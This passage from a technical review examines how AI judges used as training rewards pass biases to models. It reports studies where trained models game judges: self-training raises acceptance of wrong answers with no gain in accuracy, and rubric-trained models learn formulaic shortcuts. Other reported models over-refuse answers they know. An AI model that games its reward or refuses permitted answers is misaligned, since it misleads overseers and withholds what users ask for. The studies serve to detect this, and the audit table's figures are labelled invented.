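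With a larger panel, a single dissenting judge could cause an answer to be removed, because the mask compares the highest rating with the lowest. Liu and colleagues warn that this judge may be the only one to have spotted a safety problem. They scored the removed answers again later to recover some training value from them, but this didn't work. A developer could instead try two methods that Liu and colleagues didn't test. One is to have people review a sample of the removed answers. The other is to subtract each judge's usual severity before measuring disagreement, so that the mask doesn't remove answers just because one judge is more lenient.

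### Doubts that a whole panel shares

Combining judges can't remove a bias they share. Yue and Vance (2026) give an example in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. The judges had no answer key. At their default settings they accepted many wrong answers, so the researchers also tested stricter settings, including one where each judge accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before this training.

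At that setting, the judges were especially likely to reject answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Llama's 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that it answered correctly, and a Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously gotten right, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It had retained most of the answers, since it got 94% of the refused questions right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

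To establish the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, and 97% when all of them were.

A majority vote of five judges from different developers didn't help. The panel distinguished right from wrong answers better than any of its members, but at the same strict setting it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. After training on the panel's verdicts, the Llama model refused 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Qwen model refused 85%. Because a panel is more accurate, a developer might be able to use a more lenient setting. At that setting, this panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a model that way.

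Training can also lead judges to share errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou had it answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed the same. Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers.

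| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted after self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one training run. Over three runs, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after self-training.

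The panel failed mainly because each judge on its own accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Correlated errors mattered less. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, and they would still have accepted about 497 if their errors had been independent. When Zhou then used the panel as the training judge, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

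The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy is smaller when the model is usually right, because there are fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, their accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The effect also varied between runs, appearing in three of five when Gemma was both the trained model and the judge.

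### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge commit to its own answer before it evaluates the model's. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the model's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A stricter version hides the model's answer until the judge has solved the problem. Zhou used this version as the training reward in three runs, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The trained model didn't become more accurate, but it didn't learn to fool the judge either.

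Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing first made the smallest judge slightly worse. The method also requires answers that software can match, so it doesn't suit advice about a headache, which has no single correct wording. A predecessor that makes the same mistakes as its successor would write down the same wrong answer and accept the successor's. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

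Yue and Vance propose doing without a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this did about as well as training with a real answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the capitals of former states that they had known. The method doesn't pass on an outside judge's doubts, but it rewards any mistake the model makes consistently. The researchers needed labelled questions to find a better cut-off than 20 for one of the six combinations of model and dataset.

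### What rotation could and could not remove

Judge rotation means changing which judge supplies the training signal between batches, training stages or model generations. Apparently, no published experiment has rotated judges between generations and measured whether a preference fades. NVIDIA changed its judge between Nemotron generations, but it changed much else at the same time.

The closest test within training is *LASeR* (2024), a method that learns which of several reward models to use for each prompt. It did better than choosing a reward model at random, using a fixed one or averaging them all. Choosing at random is a simple form of rotation, so this result suggests that the choice of judge matters more than rotation itself. But the experiments measured performance on tasks such as reasoning and following instructions, not whether the trained model had picked up a reward model's preferences.

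In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rotated the criteria but kept the same judge. At each training step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on science questions with the full rubric, its score from an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell 21.5 points from its peak. With half the criteria left out, the score fell 16.4 points. Rotation reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, perhaps because the judge still credited the same kinds of answer whichever criteria remained.

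Judge rotation averages out random errors and any biases that point in opposite directions, but not a bias that every judge shares.

Suppose judges P and Q both add 0.05 for long answers. P also adds 0.05 for bullet points, while Q subtracts 0.05 for them. With β at 10, as in the first example of the theory section, each generation's training moves the log-odds of a style by 0.5. The table starts from an even split and assumes that P judges the first generation when the two alternate.

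| Schedule | Bullet points in generations 1 to 4 | Long answers in generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| P always, continued weights | 62%, 73%, 82%, 88% | 88% |
| P and Q alternate by generation, continued weights | 62%, 50%, 62%, 50% | 88% |
| P and Q alternate by generation, fresh base | 62%, 38%, 62%, 38% | 62% |
| P and Q alternate by batch, continued weights | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 88% |

Alternating judges between batches cancels the preference for bullet points in every model. Alternating them between generations cancels it only in every second model, and only if each model continues from the last one's weights. If every generation starts from a fresh base, each released model has its own judge's preference on bullet points. No schedule affects the preference for long answers, because P and Q share it.

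Real judges have both kinds of bias. In the training runs by Liu and colleagues, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. Training lengthened them to 3,016 with Gemini as the judge, 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini, 4,260 with DeepSeek and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. Rotating these four judges might produce an intermediate length, but even Gemini nearly doubled the original length. Better medical answers may need to be somewhat longer, but not necessarily this much longer. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the answers averaged 1,815 characters and scored no worse. For a shared bias like this one, correcting the reward directly works better than changing the judge.

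The results on factual questions are similar. When one judge rejected a correct answer that another accepted, the model trained with the first judge was more likely to refuse it. Yue and Vance found this in 43 of 44 pairs of judges. Rotation could average out such differences, but it would probably not have preserved the correct answers about the capitals of former states, which the majority vote also failed to preserve. If five judges take turns, a correct answer that only two of them accept earns an average of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". Rotation would therefore favour much the same answers as a majority vote.

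### The cost of changing the scale

Each new judge also scores on a different scale. In Yue and Vance's experiments, an OLMo judge accepted 35% of a Qwen model's answers when the threshold on its estimated probability that an answer was correct was set at 0.84. A Gemma judge needed a threshold of 0.998 to accept the same share of the same model's answers. A developer who replaced OLMo with Gemma and kept the old threshold would accept more than half of the answers.

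GRPO usually cancels a difference in severity between judges when one judge scores the whole group, but it doesn't here because software fixes the reward for "I don't know" at 0.5 whichever judge is used. A stricter judge lowers the reward for answering but not for declining, so the model learns to decline more often. The same could happen in any system that combines a judge's score with a fixed penalty or bonus.

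A developer who rotates judges would therefore have to set each one's threshold separately, using answers whose quality is already known. In essay scoring, about 100 human scores were enough to correct a judge's average, but that doesn't correct its preferences. Every change of judge also shifts the average reward abruptly, which makes it harder to see whether the model is improving. Rotating judges within a group of answers would be worse, since an answer could win just because a more lenient judge scored it. *Rubric Dropout* avoids the equivalent problem by scoring every answer in a group on the same criteria.

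### Rescoring with an unrelated judge

Many researchers now have a judge from another model family score the finished model. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, for example, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to talk with simulated dementia patients, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. They chose Claude Opus 4.7 for the final scoring so that a shared family style wouldn't affect the results.

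This check can reveal a problem that the training judge's scores hide. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs of Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers against the same rubrics. Early in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three outside judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied. By the end, they rejected 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges came from OpenAI, so the difference is more likely to reflect their accuracy than their lineage, though each run happened only once.

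The check is more informative when the outside judge scores the same answers as the training judge. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a trained model gained 0.039 according to its Gemini training judge but only 0.023 according to GPT-5.4-mini, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers generated new answers for the second judge, so some of the difference may come from the answers. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by regrading saved answers. When GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, scores fell by 3.1 points out of 100 for the model trained by GPT-4o-mini and 5.1 for the one trained by GPT-4o, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 for models trained by the other single judges. We would expect this pattern if a GPT grader favoured models that GPT judges had trained, but the comparison includes only two such models.

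Two judges may score the same answers differently because one is stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap and look at how it changes during training. In their medical run, the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, while the outside judge's score peaked at 31% and then fell. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount.

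That is true of a judge's severity but not of its preference for a style. Suppose the outside judge always takes two points off for bullet points. As bullet points spread from 10% of answers to 60%, its average deduction grows from 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the score falls even if quality stays the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an outside judge's errors could change with the model. To rule this out, they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the model's answers had changed, and they found signs of formulaic shortcuts.

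An outside judge with the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside judges compare the trained model with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so the model gained little by leaving anything out.

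The outside judge may also share the training judge's mistakes, as Zhou's Llama and Gemma judges did. A lower score from the outside judge is a good reason to investigate, but its agreement with the training judge is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### An audit of one suspected preference

These results suggest how a developer could test whether a judge has passed a preference to a new model. Suppose judge J descends from the new model's predecessor, and the developer suspects that J rewards the reassuring phrase from the headache example.

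1. **Record the judge's lineage.** The record should cover J's starting weights, the models that wrote or labelled its training data, its exact version, and its prompt and thresholds. It should also name any model that J helped to train. This identifies the judges most likely to share J's preferences, but family names are an unreliable guide. Two models with no publicly known link made nearly identical mistakes in one earlier comparison, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no disagreement about each other's students.

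2. **Keep an anchor set that no judge has scored.** People or verifiable outcomes should supply its scores, and the answers must stay out of training. Zhou's hidden answer key is an example, and without it the rise from 72% to 94% would have looked like progress. Answer keys need checking too. One of those that Yue and Vance used rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, often because it listed too few acceptable wordings, and Llama ended up slightly worse after training on it than before. For the phrase, the set should include pairs of answers that are identical except for the phrase. It also helps to count J's errors separately for each kind of question before training, since an overall error rate would not have revealed the doubt about former states.

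3. **Rescore saved answers with a judge kept out of training.** The developer should do this at several points during training, on the same answers that J scored, both with and without the rubric. If the scores diverge, people can read the answers on which the judges disagree most.

4. **Train small paired runs that differ only in the judge.** One group of runs uses J and another uses an unrelated judge adjusted to be equally strict. A third group uses J again, but software deletes the phrase from each answer before J reads it. This is similar to changing the twelve verdicts by hand, because it removes one preference and leaves the rest of the judge alone. Each group needs several runs. With one judge at a moderate setting, five of Yue and Vance's runs lost anywhere from 10% to 68% of the former-state capitals.

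5. **Compare the trained models on the suspected preference.** The developer counts how often each model uses the phrase in answers to new prompts, which requires no judge. General measures can miss the change. In Yue and Vance's experiments, models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, and models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6, although only the first group had given up most of a category.

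Here are some invented results from the last two steps, with four runs in each group.

| Training judge | Answers with the phrase in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| J | 29%, 31%, 38%, 42% | 35% |
| Unrelated judge | 19%, 22%, 24%, 27% | 23% |
| J, with the phrase deleted before judging | 17%, 19%, 21%, 23% | 20% |

The first and third rows show that J's reaction to the phrase raised use of the phrase by about 15 points. Comparing J only with the unrelated judge would have given an estimate of 12 points, perhaps because that judge also slightly favors the phrase. If the developer had trained only one model with each judge, the difference could have been from 2 to 23 points.

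This tests a single generation. To find out whether the preference persists, the developer would have to use the trained models from the first and third rows as judges for another set of runs, then count the phrase again.
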